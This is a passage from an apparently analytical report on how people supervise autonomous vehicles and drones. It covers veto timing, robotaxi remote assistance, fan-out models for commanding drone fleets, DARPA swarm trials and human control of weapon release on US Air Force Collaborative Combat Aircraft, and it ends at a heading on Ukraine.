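A supervisor on the loop has a real chance to stop an action only if:

time before the action > delay to the supervisor + noticing + understanding + deciding + delay of the return signal

The supervisor's time to step in starts when the vehicle first sends information that something is wrong, and ends when the vehicle can no longer change course or call off the action. The supervisor's reply has to reach the vehicle before then.

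The table shows three cases, with invented but plausible times. For the boat, noticing, understanding and deciding take 22 seconds in total. That is consistent with a study of highly automated inland vessels, which found takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios.

| | Boat heading for a rock | Strike with 10 seconds' warning | Submerged vehicle that reports every six hours |
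|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the supervisor | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | Up to 6 hours |
| Noticing | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Understanding | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Deciding | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Return signal | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | Seconds, if the vehicle waits for an answer |
| Time needed | 23 seconds | 18 seconds | Up to about 6 hours 8 minutes |
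| Time before the action | 50 seconds | 10 seconds | As long as the order makes it wait |

The boat travels at 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots. Its camera shows the rock from 300 metres away, and it needs 50 metres to turn. That leaves 250 metres, or 50 seconds, which is 27 seconds more than the supervisor needs. If fog hides the rock until the boat is 150 metres away, the supervisor has only 20 seconds and the veto comes too late. The veto also comes too late in clear weather if the supervisor spends the first half minute looking at another boat.

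For the strike, the two signals over a satellite link take 2 of the 10 seconds, which leaves the supervisor 8. That is enough time to press "cancel", since drivers often react in under 3 seconds, but it takes much longer to establish whether the vehicle on the screen is a military truck and who is standing next to it. A supervisor who can't finish that assessment in time has to either let an unchecked strike go ahead or cancel it without knowing whether the target was valid.

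The result would be different if the supervisor had already been watching the target for an hour. The supervisor would understand most of the situation and would only have to notice a change, such as a bus pulling up. If that cuts the time needed for understanding to 3 seconds, the total is 9 seconds, which leaves barely enough time for a veto. A 10-second warning may therefore be long enough or too short, depending on what the supervisor knows when it starts.

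Requiring a supervisor to approve a strike, instead of allowing them to veto it, has a larger effect than a faster link, because the strike doesn't go ahead if the supervisor runs out of time. Koopman considers it unjust to blame an operator whose job makes a mistake inevitable, and a supervisor who has too little time to use a veto seems to be in that position.

For the submerged vehicle, the delay depends on when the event happens. If the vehicle detects an unknown object just after a report, the crew hears about it nearly six hours later. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle could have travelled more than 32 kilometres by then. If it dives again before the crew has answered, it won't receive the answer for another six hours.

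Nobody can veto what this vehicle does between reports, but the planner can order it to wait for an answer to its next report before taking certain actions. Waiting does little harm when the vehicle finds a mine on the seabed, because the mine will usually still be there in six hours. Waiting won't work for a moving submarine, so the planner has to decide before launch what the vehicle may do if it finds one.

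### Driverless cars that ask for help

Robotaxis provide the most civil experience with directing vehicles without steering them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. No agent watches a particular car. In Koopman's terms, most agents are decision-makers, and a senior team in the United States also acts as responders.

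When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent answers or suggests a path, and the car's software checks the suggestion and may reject it. Waymo's letter gives the average time from question to answer as "a matter of seconds". In most cases, the software resolves the question before the agent replies.

Waymo says it doesn't use its agents to avoid collisions, and the delay in a remote response supports that choice. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 78 metres in 5 seconds. The network link causes only a small part of the delay. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a remote-driving test between two Hungarian cities in which the round trip took about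 30 milliseconds, or 120 including the software and the car's controls. The agent spends most of the remaining time reading and thinking.

Remote driving is more sensitive to delay, and the companies limit it strictly or don't allow it. Aurora's assistants can't steer its trucks, and Tesla's can take direct control only as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. The equipment doesn't always show whether a person is driving or assisting. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) describes a form of remote driving in which the car proposes a path and the person follows it manually. That person is still an operator, because the car depends on continuous remote steering.

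A remote agent's wrong answer can make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, the car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

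Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is reasonable. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject an answer to a question its own software couldn't settle. A slow link wouldn't explain the mistake, since the bus was standing still with its lights flashing.

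Delay did contribute to another error. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reports that a Waymo operator told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video but had already turned red. The article summarises lessons from Missy Cummings, lead author of the 2007 study of drone control loops, who thinks robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes.

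The industry maintains that assistants have no responsibility for safety, because the car makes the final decision. Waymo adds that its cars often request help even when they could confidently proceed. Koopman replies that if the answer changes what the car does, the person who gave it has a duty to take care. There would be no reason to request help if no answer could change anything. This seems right, and the school bus is a clear example. However, the assistant is responsible only for the answer to one question, not for the whole drive.

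Help on request also fails when a car's software doesn't recognise a problem, because the car then doesn't ask for help. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued the recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into roadworks. A passenger might have seen the mistake coming, but Waymo has no remote supervisor whose job is to watch for such mistakes.

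The other weakness is that many cars may ask for help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood still at intersections. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the spike in requests overwhelmed the remote assistance teams. If 700 cars asked 70 agents for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last cars would wait about five minutes.

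Responders have a different job. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself, and the child had minor injuries. The NTSB says a remote agent then called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent didn't need to react within a second and could help in ways the car's driving software wasn't built for.

Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. So a fleet can have a good safety record without anyone watching each car, at least on roads where the software handles nearly all emergencies. The remote agents' contribution is harder to judge, because all seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

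### Designing for a supervisor who may be late

Many engineers accept that people are slow and inattentive supervisors but argue that good design can allow for this. The vehicle should give a clear alert, wait for permission before risky steps, and do something safe until a person responds.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, built such a system for a small uncrewed vessel. A fast detector raises an alert when the camera picks up something unusual. A vision-language model, an AI that interprets pictures and text, then chooses one cautious manoeuvre from paths that other software has already checked for open water. It can also choose to hold position. The operator can take over with a joystick at any moment.

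The model was tested on 40 harbour scenes, including fires and a flag that means divers are in the water. Models that responded in less than 10 seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. The system kept the vessel farther from fires than methods that considered only obstacle positions did. A trial on the water showed that the alert, the manoeuvre and the handover worked together.

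This makes the time test easier to pass by leaving longer before the action. Once the boat has stopped short of the rock, the supervisor can take three minutes to understand the situation. The model's own delay still matters, because a boat moving at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres in 10 seconds. A demonstration on one vessel with one camera also doesn't show how often the system would choose badly in regular use.

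Under the 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, which Christensen and colleagues used as their design requirement, a ship outside its normal limits must enter a planned fallback state and notify the operator. People must be able to override its navigation at all times, and the system can't change the voyage plan without approval.

Alerts could be much better. Wróbel and colleagues asked captains about their most stressful emergency call. Of the 37 who answered, 27 said the officer on watch had briefed them effectively, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An officer can explain what has happened and what they have already tried, while an alarm often signals only that a limit has been crossed. For fleets of cars, *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that picks out the vehicles likely to need attention and explains each one's planned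 actions. Veitch and colleagues found better results with decision software, which suggests that this kind of help is worth having.

A permission gate, a point where the vehicle must stop and wait for approval, needs similar care. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants accept or decline a ship's planned manoeuvre after seeing why the system preferred it to an alternative. In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026), a position paper without an experiment, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues recommend that displays also show who is in control and which approvals are pending. An explanation lengthens one part of the time test because it takes time to read, but it shortens another.

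Safe defaults probably help most, because they work even if nobody responds. An Aurora truck that gets no answer from an assistant carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. But stopping isn't always safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses driverless cars that stop and then take time and attention from emergency crews with more urgent work, and suggests remote help as one way to move the cars.

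The right default also depends on the vehicle. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it has to circle or fly home, and it can circle only while it has fuel. For most weapons the natural default is to hold fire. An air-defence system facing an incoming missile has no safe default, since holding fire may kill the people it protects and firing may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. This is presumably why the Patriot system could fire unless its operators objected.

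## How many vehicles one person can command

How many vehicles one person can command depends on how long each can work alone and how much attention it needs when it can't. A vehicle that stops and waits for its supervisor is safe, but it isn't carrying out its mission. A supervisor with one vehicle can usually respond promptly, but with ten, several may be waiting at once.

### The basic formula

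Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must then attend to it to restore acceptable performance. Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles one person can control effectively at once.

Suppose a search drone works well for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, for example to get a new area to search. Its whole cycle takes 10 minutes, and the operator is busy with it for only one of them. That leaves 9 minutes for nine other drones:

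FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10

The "+ 1" is the drone the operator is currently dealing with. In remote piloting, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is 1. Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the example's result to 19. A better display can therefore increase fan-out as much as a more capable drone can.

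However, interaction time tends to grow with the fleet. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. With more robots, the operator has more to check and more situations to recall. If commanding ten drones raises the interaction time from 1 minute to 1.5, fan-out drops to 7.

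The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that the operator never rests. Real drones may need help at the same time, and an operator may not notice when one does.

### Adding the waits

To allow for this, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

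WT = total time in the queue + total time unnoticed

A vehicle waits in the queue while the operator helps another one. It also waits when the operator doesn't realise it needs attention, which the paper calls a loss of situation awareness. Interaction time already includes the time a vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do.

Suppose each drone in the example waits 30 seconds in the queue and 90 seconds unnoticed:

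| | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Without waits | 9 ÷ 1 + 1 | 10 |
| With waits | 9 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) + 1 | 4 |

Two minutes of waiting per cycle reduce the estimate by 60%.

The estimate of 4 drones may be slightly too low. The formula counts a drone's time in the queue against the operator, who is helping another drone during that time, so it arguably counts the same time twice. But leaving out the queue altogether would raise the estimate only to 4.6. Most of the loss comes from the time when problems go unnoticed, and counting that time seems fair because Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was doing nothing else.

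They measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers with some experience as pilots. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened. There were two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected events in one and 13 in the other.

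Each person used one of four displays. The simplest listed the schedule as a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with an aircraft's problem, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Unnoticed problems lasted far longer, at 264 seconds, and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the times from the harder session into the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

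The 36% loss was for the most automated version. Its operators handled the weapons only by exception, but they still had to adjust the routes and still missed problems. People using the display that recommended changes unexpectedly became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods it predicted and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. In the harder session, they couldn't effectively control even their four aircraft.

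The exact percentages don't mean much because only three people used each display. The experiment also never varied the number of aircraft, so the drops are in a calculated limit rather than in the number of aircraft people could be seen to handle. The finding that operators miss problems is easier to believe because it fits the research on vigilance. It also matters for design, since responding faster shortens a queue but doesn't help a vehicle if nobody knows it is in trouble.

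### What the operator believes the robot can do

Neglect time is harder to measure than it looks. Olsen and Wood first placed a simulated robot at random, gave it a goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. The times were consistently longer than in real use. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and often gave it only short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones.

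*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. The less accurate the human's estimate is, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In the study's own test, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it.

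Checking the drone from the example too early or too late reduces how much work the fleet can do. If its operator checks it after 4 minutes instead of 9, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 5, half the number of drones the operator could command. If the operator trusts it to work alone for 15 minutes, it works for 9 and then sits idle for 6. With ten such drones, only about six are working at any moment.

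Perkins (2025) develops this approach over three experiments in the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* and concludes that better robots alone don't let a person control more of them. The operator's habits of attention also have to match what the robots can do. For example, doubling a drone's neglect time could bring no benefit until operators learned to leave it alone for longer.

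### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Another way to find the limit is to test people with larger and larger fleets. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the city, and they could take over any one drone by hand. Each pilot spent 7 minutes with each fleet size. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing.

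| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

The larger fleets got more done, but their pilots knew less about them. Most of this drop in awareness came as fleets grew from five drones to ten, while output per drone hardly changed. A company that measured only output might conclude that ten drones were as easy to supervise as five.

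The pilots' limits may not fully explain the fall in output per drone at 15, because the course had only 532 points and the drones were running out of work. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. Six people are too few to establish a limit, and they disagreed about what it was. One said that five drones would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

The pilots also worked differently when they had more drones. With five, they adjusted routes to finish the job faster, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts, which is management by exception. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that they could monitor and control each group as one.

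### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which ended with a trial at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small ground robots and drones had to search a mock town, find a high-value target and secure it. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the team led by Raytheon BBN and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

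The team planned the mission in advance. During the mission, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't see the robots directly. The commander decided when to start each phase and responded to what the robots found, usually by choosing a tactic (such as surveying a building) and a location. Software picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own path. Drones with low batteries returned by themselves, and others could take over their tasks.

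Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm turned these into a workload estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range. The share was higher in the most demanding shifts:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Commanders | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, with official visitors | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 1 | 7.7% |
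| 17 November, midday, high wind and network failures | 81 physical, 30 to 125 simulated | 1 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 2 | None, for the one commander measured |

The largest swarm had two commanders, who divided half of the town between them that afternoon while another team used the other half. On 16 November, a single commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes and used 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, in the rest of the shift. These are totals for each period, not the number of vehicles moving at once.

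The workload figures also need some caution. The commander's job was mainly visual, but the headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model in place of measured visual workload. They took the overload threshold from earlier work in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. Stress seems to have raised some estimates, and the commanders generally rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. Low readings can also mean that nothing was happening, as on 18 November, when the monitored commander's workload dropped while the team waited for a mission plan to start.

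Vehicles launched together blocked one another, and the simulated enemy disabled many before they got far. On 17 November, the mobile network that connected the robots kept failing. The longest period of overload, just over four minutes, occurred that day, while the commander was using only simulated vehicles and struggling with the system. Later that day, drones of one older model began falling, probably because of the wind. The commander needed to recall the others but had lost their position data. In another shift, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and one commander described the team as "flying blind".

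The size of the swarm could also change within minutes. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people by showing 34 volunteers short clips of coloured drones and asking which colour had vanished. Compared with clips where the swarm had stayed the same size, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher when it had just shrunk slightly to that size, and the same or lower when it had just grown slightly to it. When the size changed by eight or more drones, these differences disappeared, but people made more mistakes after an increase. The effects were modest, and software would normally report a missing drone, but a commander whose swarm has just shrunk may still need longer to recover than one whose swarm was already that size.

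Both commanders in Adams and colleagues' study had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Someone else ran the software that assigned the robots, others changed batteries and watched for danger, and the team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the second team at Fort Campbell, from Northrop Grumman, in which a commander made the decisions and a separate operator entered them. The team had two other core staff and eight or nine people in the field, and it brought 274 robots. In one opening move, the operator sent out all the available robots by placing 14 marks on a map, such as search areas, routes and timers. But the ground robots couldn't steer precisely enough to enter buildings by themselves, so the team took part mainly in the mission's first phase, surveillance.

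One trained person can direct about a hundred small robots through a prepared search if other people look after the machines. The trials are weaker evidence for tasks that require judgement about what the robots have found, because printed markers stood in for people, bombs and buildings, and a robot that read a marker correctly could look up what it represented. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might add to the commander's work.

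### Commanding a group

The fan-out formula shows why nobody could have supervised these robots one by one. A fan-out of 100 requires a neglect time 99 times as long as the interaction time. If each robot needed 30 seconds of attention, it would have to work alone for almost 50 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

Group commands avoid this because the time to give an order hardly depends on how many robots carry it out. The plan on 16 November opened with eight tactics, each for several vehicles. Oregon State University quotes Adams as comparing the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments instead of moving each player. The commander doesn't need to know which drone surveys the church as long as one does. If that drone fails, the software can send another, and the commander may not need to be involved.

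This depends on the robots being interchangeable. A person can command a hundred robots as eight groups for most of a mission and then be overloaded by three that need individual attention. At Fort Campbell, physical and simulated drones were sometimes in use together, and the software would assign either kind to a task. A physical drone that took off unexpectedly could have injured the crew working around it, so one commander had to pick out simulated drones individually. That commander reported feeling "red lined" whenever the software couldn't be trusted to choose. Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload, as did getting a ground robot into exactly the right spot.

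Group command also has drawbacks when everything works. Perkins found that it allows larger teams but makes it harder for the operator to observe and direct any one robot. Mistakes can also affect more vehicles than when a pilot flies a single aircraft, because a commander who starts the wrong phase of a plan may send dozens to the wrong place. One of the commanders at Fort Campbell said this risk made the start of a mission a time of little work but great anxiety.

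### When the operator drops out

A separate DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), worked on groups of aircraft that could continue without an operator. According to DARPA's *CODE*, giving each aircraft its own crew, as with the Predator, made large groups expensive and hard to manage.

In tests in Arizona in 2018, a mission commander supervised the aircraft at first. Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration* reports that when communications became poor or failed, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. In February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft. I-Connect007's *In the Sky and on the Ground, Collaboration Vital to DARPA’s CODE* says that they carried out their mission objectives even with communications down and no GPS.

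These accounts of successful demonstrations don't show how many aircraft the commander could have supervised. The fan-out formula no longer applies while the link is down, because the commander can't interact with the aircraft. The commander could launch 20 aircraft or 200 and would supervise none of them until the link returned. The number one person could command would therefore depend on how good the mission order was and how much damage people were willing to risk if the order was wrong.

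### One pilot, one drone

In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) bar anyone from piloting more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. The FAA has granted waivers for light shows, in which one person can launch hundreds of drones that each follow a stored path. In August 2025, it proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, staff would oversee largely automated flights instead of piloting them, and one person could be responsible for several aircraft.

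A limit of one drone per person is about right for drones flown by hand, because they need almost constant attention. For drones that can fly their whole route alone, that limit has little to do with how many a person can manage. Any fixed limit for automated drones would be hard to justify, since the same person might manage fifteen in open country and three near an airport.

Fighter pilots may soon have to command several uncrewed aircraft while flying their own. The US Air Force plans to pair its fighters with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside them and take orders from the pilot. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all these systems are connected. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports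 that the Air Force hasn't made clear how many drones it expects each pilot to manage. Earlier suggestions ranged from three to eight.

Those numbers are small compared with the hundred robots at Fort Campbell, but the commanders there worked in a room and had no aircraft to fly. If a fighter pilot can spare a third of their attention for drones like the one in the worked example, the basic estimate falls from ten to about three, and the estimate that includes waits falls from four to just over one.

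Cropsey proposes making the pilot's decisions simple and largely intuitive. Group orders would help with tasks such as searching an area, because the pilot could send four aircraft with one instruction. They would help much less with weapons if the pilot has to approve each shot, because four aircraft that each find a target would still give the pilot four separate decisions.

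## Combat aircraft and attack drones: what is delegated today

A fighter pilot who commands several drones gives them tasks and leaves the flying to their software. The US Air Force is buying two types of drone for this role under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Their prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. In Ukraine, where drones are already used for much of the fighting, people have flown most attack drones by hand, but some now steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked.

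*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force intends to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032, out of a planned fleet of 1,000. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts for both designs in June 2026. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes about $1 billion to buy aircraft and $1.37 billion for further research and development, according to Stassis's earlier article, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

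### Flight software, mission software and a person

Flight software keeps a CCA stable and follows the course it receives. It can also handle takeoff and landing at the push of a button. Mission software sets that course by turning an order such as "patrol here" into turns, speeds and altitudes. It uses mission logic, constraints and control laws that engineers validated beforehand, according to Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming*. A person chooses the tasks, changes them during the flight and decides about weapons.

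Mission software is separate from the software that flies the aircraft, much as in the two-computer design of research submersibles. The U.S. Air Force owns A-GRA, the standard that connects mission software to the aircraft, so that it can replace one company's software without replacing the aircraft. The Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) names Collins Aerospace as the supplier of mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A.

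In 2025, an MQ-20 Avenger, the older drone that stands in for CCAs in many tests, switched between two companies' mission software during a single flight, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). A common standard can ensure that both programs receive "patrol here" correctly, but they may still fly the patrol differently, so a pilot commanding the drone who has learned what to expect from one program could misjudge the other.

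Operators can command a CCA without a cockpit, even one on the ground. In spring 2026, an Air Force unit that develops tactics for CCAs flew a YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California, with a rugged laptop as its main ground equipment. By Anduril's account in TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*, operators used the laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, assign tasks in flight and collect data afterwards. The unit's commander said that no engineer or test pilot controlled any of the flights, which is fairly good evidence that ordinary crews can learn the job.

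### Four flights in 2026

The Air Force and its contractors publicised four flights in 2026 that tested how people give orders to such aircraft.

| Aircraft and date | Who gave orders | Interface | Orders | Simulated | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A, February | An operator on the ground | Ground station console | "Various commands" over four hours | Not stated | What the commands were |
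| MQ-20, February | An F-22 pilot in flight | Tablet | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, patrol, engage a threat | The engagement | What the threat was and how the engagement went |
| MQ-20, spring | An F-35 pilot on the ground | Tablet | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, send back other aircraft's positions | No combat task reported | The exact date |
| YFQ-44A, October | An F-22 pilot in flight | Not specified | "High-level" directives | The combat tasks | The manoeuvres, the tasks and the mission software |

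General Atomics says the YFQ-42A carried out its operator's commands "with high accuracy", but gives no measure of accuracy. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026), a news item about Collins's software, says the same flight "paired the YFQ-42A with crewed fighter aircraft". General Atomics mentions no fighters, and *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) dates the first flights of crewed fighters alongside either CCA to the following summer. The news item therefore probably describes the software's intended use as if it had happened on that flight.

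The February flight with the F-22 followed a similar one in October 2025. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) calls the February flight "a live engagement between the MQ-20 and the F-22", which sounds like combat, but The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the threat engagement as simulated. The company's wording may be defensible, because military testers often use "live" for real aircraft in the air as opposed to computer-generated ones, but few readers of a press release would know this usage.

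Of the demonstrations, the one with the F-35 in spring differed most from its headlines. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) notes that the fighter was parked when its pilot sent the commands. Autonodyne, which makes the tablet software, also says so in its June announcement and adds that the drone flew for three and a half hours. The demonstration was a useful test of sending orders through low-orbit satellites to an aircraft beyond the horizon. But a pilot in a parked fighter can give the tablet their full attention, and the worry about CCAs is that pilots will have too little attention left for them. The event looks more like a successful test of a radio link and a tablet than "the beginning of operational readiness", as a General Atomics vice president calls it in the company's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced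 Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026).

The October flight is the strongest evidence of the four, because the drone was an actual CCA and the person commanding it was flying a fighter at the time. During the summer, fighters had flown in formation with both CCA designs without controlling them. This time, the F-22 pilot gave broad instructions and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the movements. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback", as Adams had called the commander of a hundred robots at Fort Campbell, but this pilot commanded only one drone. Airforce Technology notes that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the combat tasks.

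In all four flights, the vehicle steered itself and a person gave it tasks. Nobody has published how many orders the pilots gave, how many the aircraft carried out as intended, or how often someone had to correct it. The Fort Campbell trials, by contrast, had mishaps but produced thousands of workload estimates and a record of what broke. The Air Force has good reasons to keep combat tactics secret and may well hold excellent data, but outsiders still have no basis for judging whether one pilot could command four of these aircraft in a fight.

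### Claims ahead of the flights

Shield AI claims the most autonomy for its software, Hivemind. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Hivemind "assumes the role of a human pilot or operator". Shield AI also said the software could reroute the YFQ-44A around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions without direct human intervention.

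When the company made these statements in February, engineers had installed Hivemind on the YFQ-44A and were testing it, but it had not yet flown on the aircraft. The Air Force also obscured this when it announced that month that both software companies had started semi-autonomous flight testing on their respective aircraft. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reported more than a week later that Anduril and Shield AI had yet to make a joint CCA flight.

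The claims had some basis, because Hivemind had already flown on the MQ-20, Navy target drones and helicopters, and such software can easily steer around a no-fly zone. But the phrase "pilot or operator" is too broad. It covers both the person who steers and the person who decides what the aircraft is for, and the Air Force says it wants to automate only the steering.

### Who decides to fire

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The official release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that CCAs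 can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

Whether those two statements are consistent depends on what the parameters are. Suppose a pilot points to one aircraft on a display and orders the CCA to shoot it down. The software flies the CCA into position, picks the best moment and releases the missile. The pilot has chosen the target, and the software only carries out the attack. Now suppose the pilot orders the CCA to shoot down any hostile aircraft that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes. The pilot has again made a decision and set parameters, but the software selects each target, and the pilot might not know that a shot is coming.

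The first order would clearly keep the Air Force's promise. The second could satisfy a loose reading of it, which the service might be tempted to adopt under the pressure of war. Promising that someone is in command "at all times" also means that a CCA must hold its fire whenever it loses its data link.

New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* gives a more detailed account of the July test than the Air Force does. In this account, Anduril's software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the software took over again for the release. This may be accurate, but the target was digital, so the drone had no real aircraft to find or misidentify. The test could show that an order to fire reaches the missile and that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but not that the drone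 would tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons allows some systems to select and engage targets under human supervision, for example to defend a base or a ship against a mass attack. New Atlas's claim that standard US protocol forbids autonomous weapon release is therefore too strong. The Air Force has chosen to require human release of every weapon on its CCAs, and it could change that policy.

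The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights checked that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, both designs are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, which should show more about how they work with other aircraft.

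### Ukraine: flying by hand, and the last stretch

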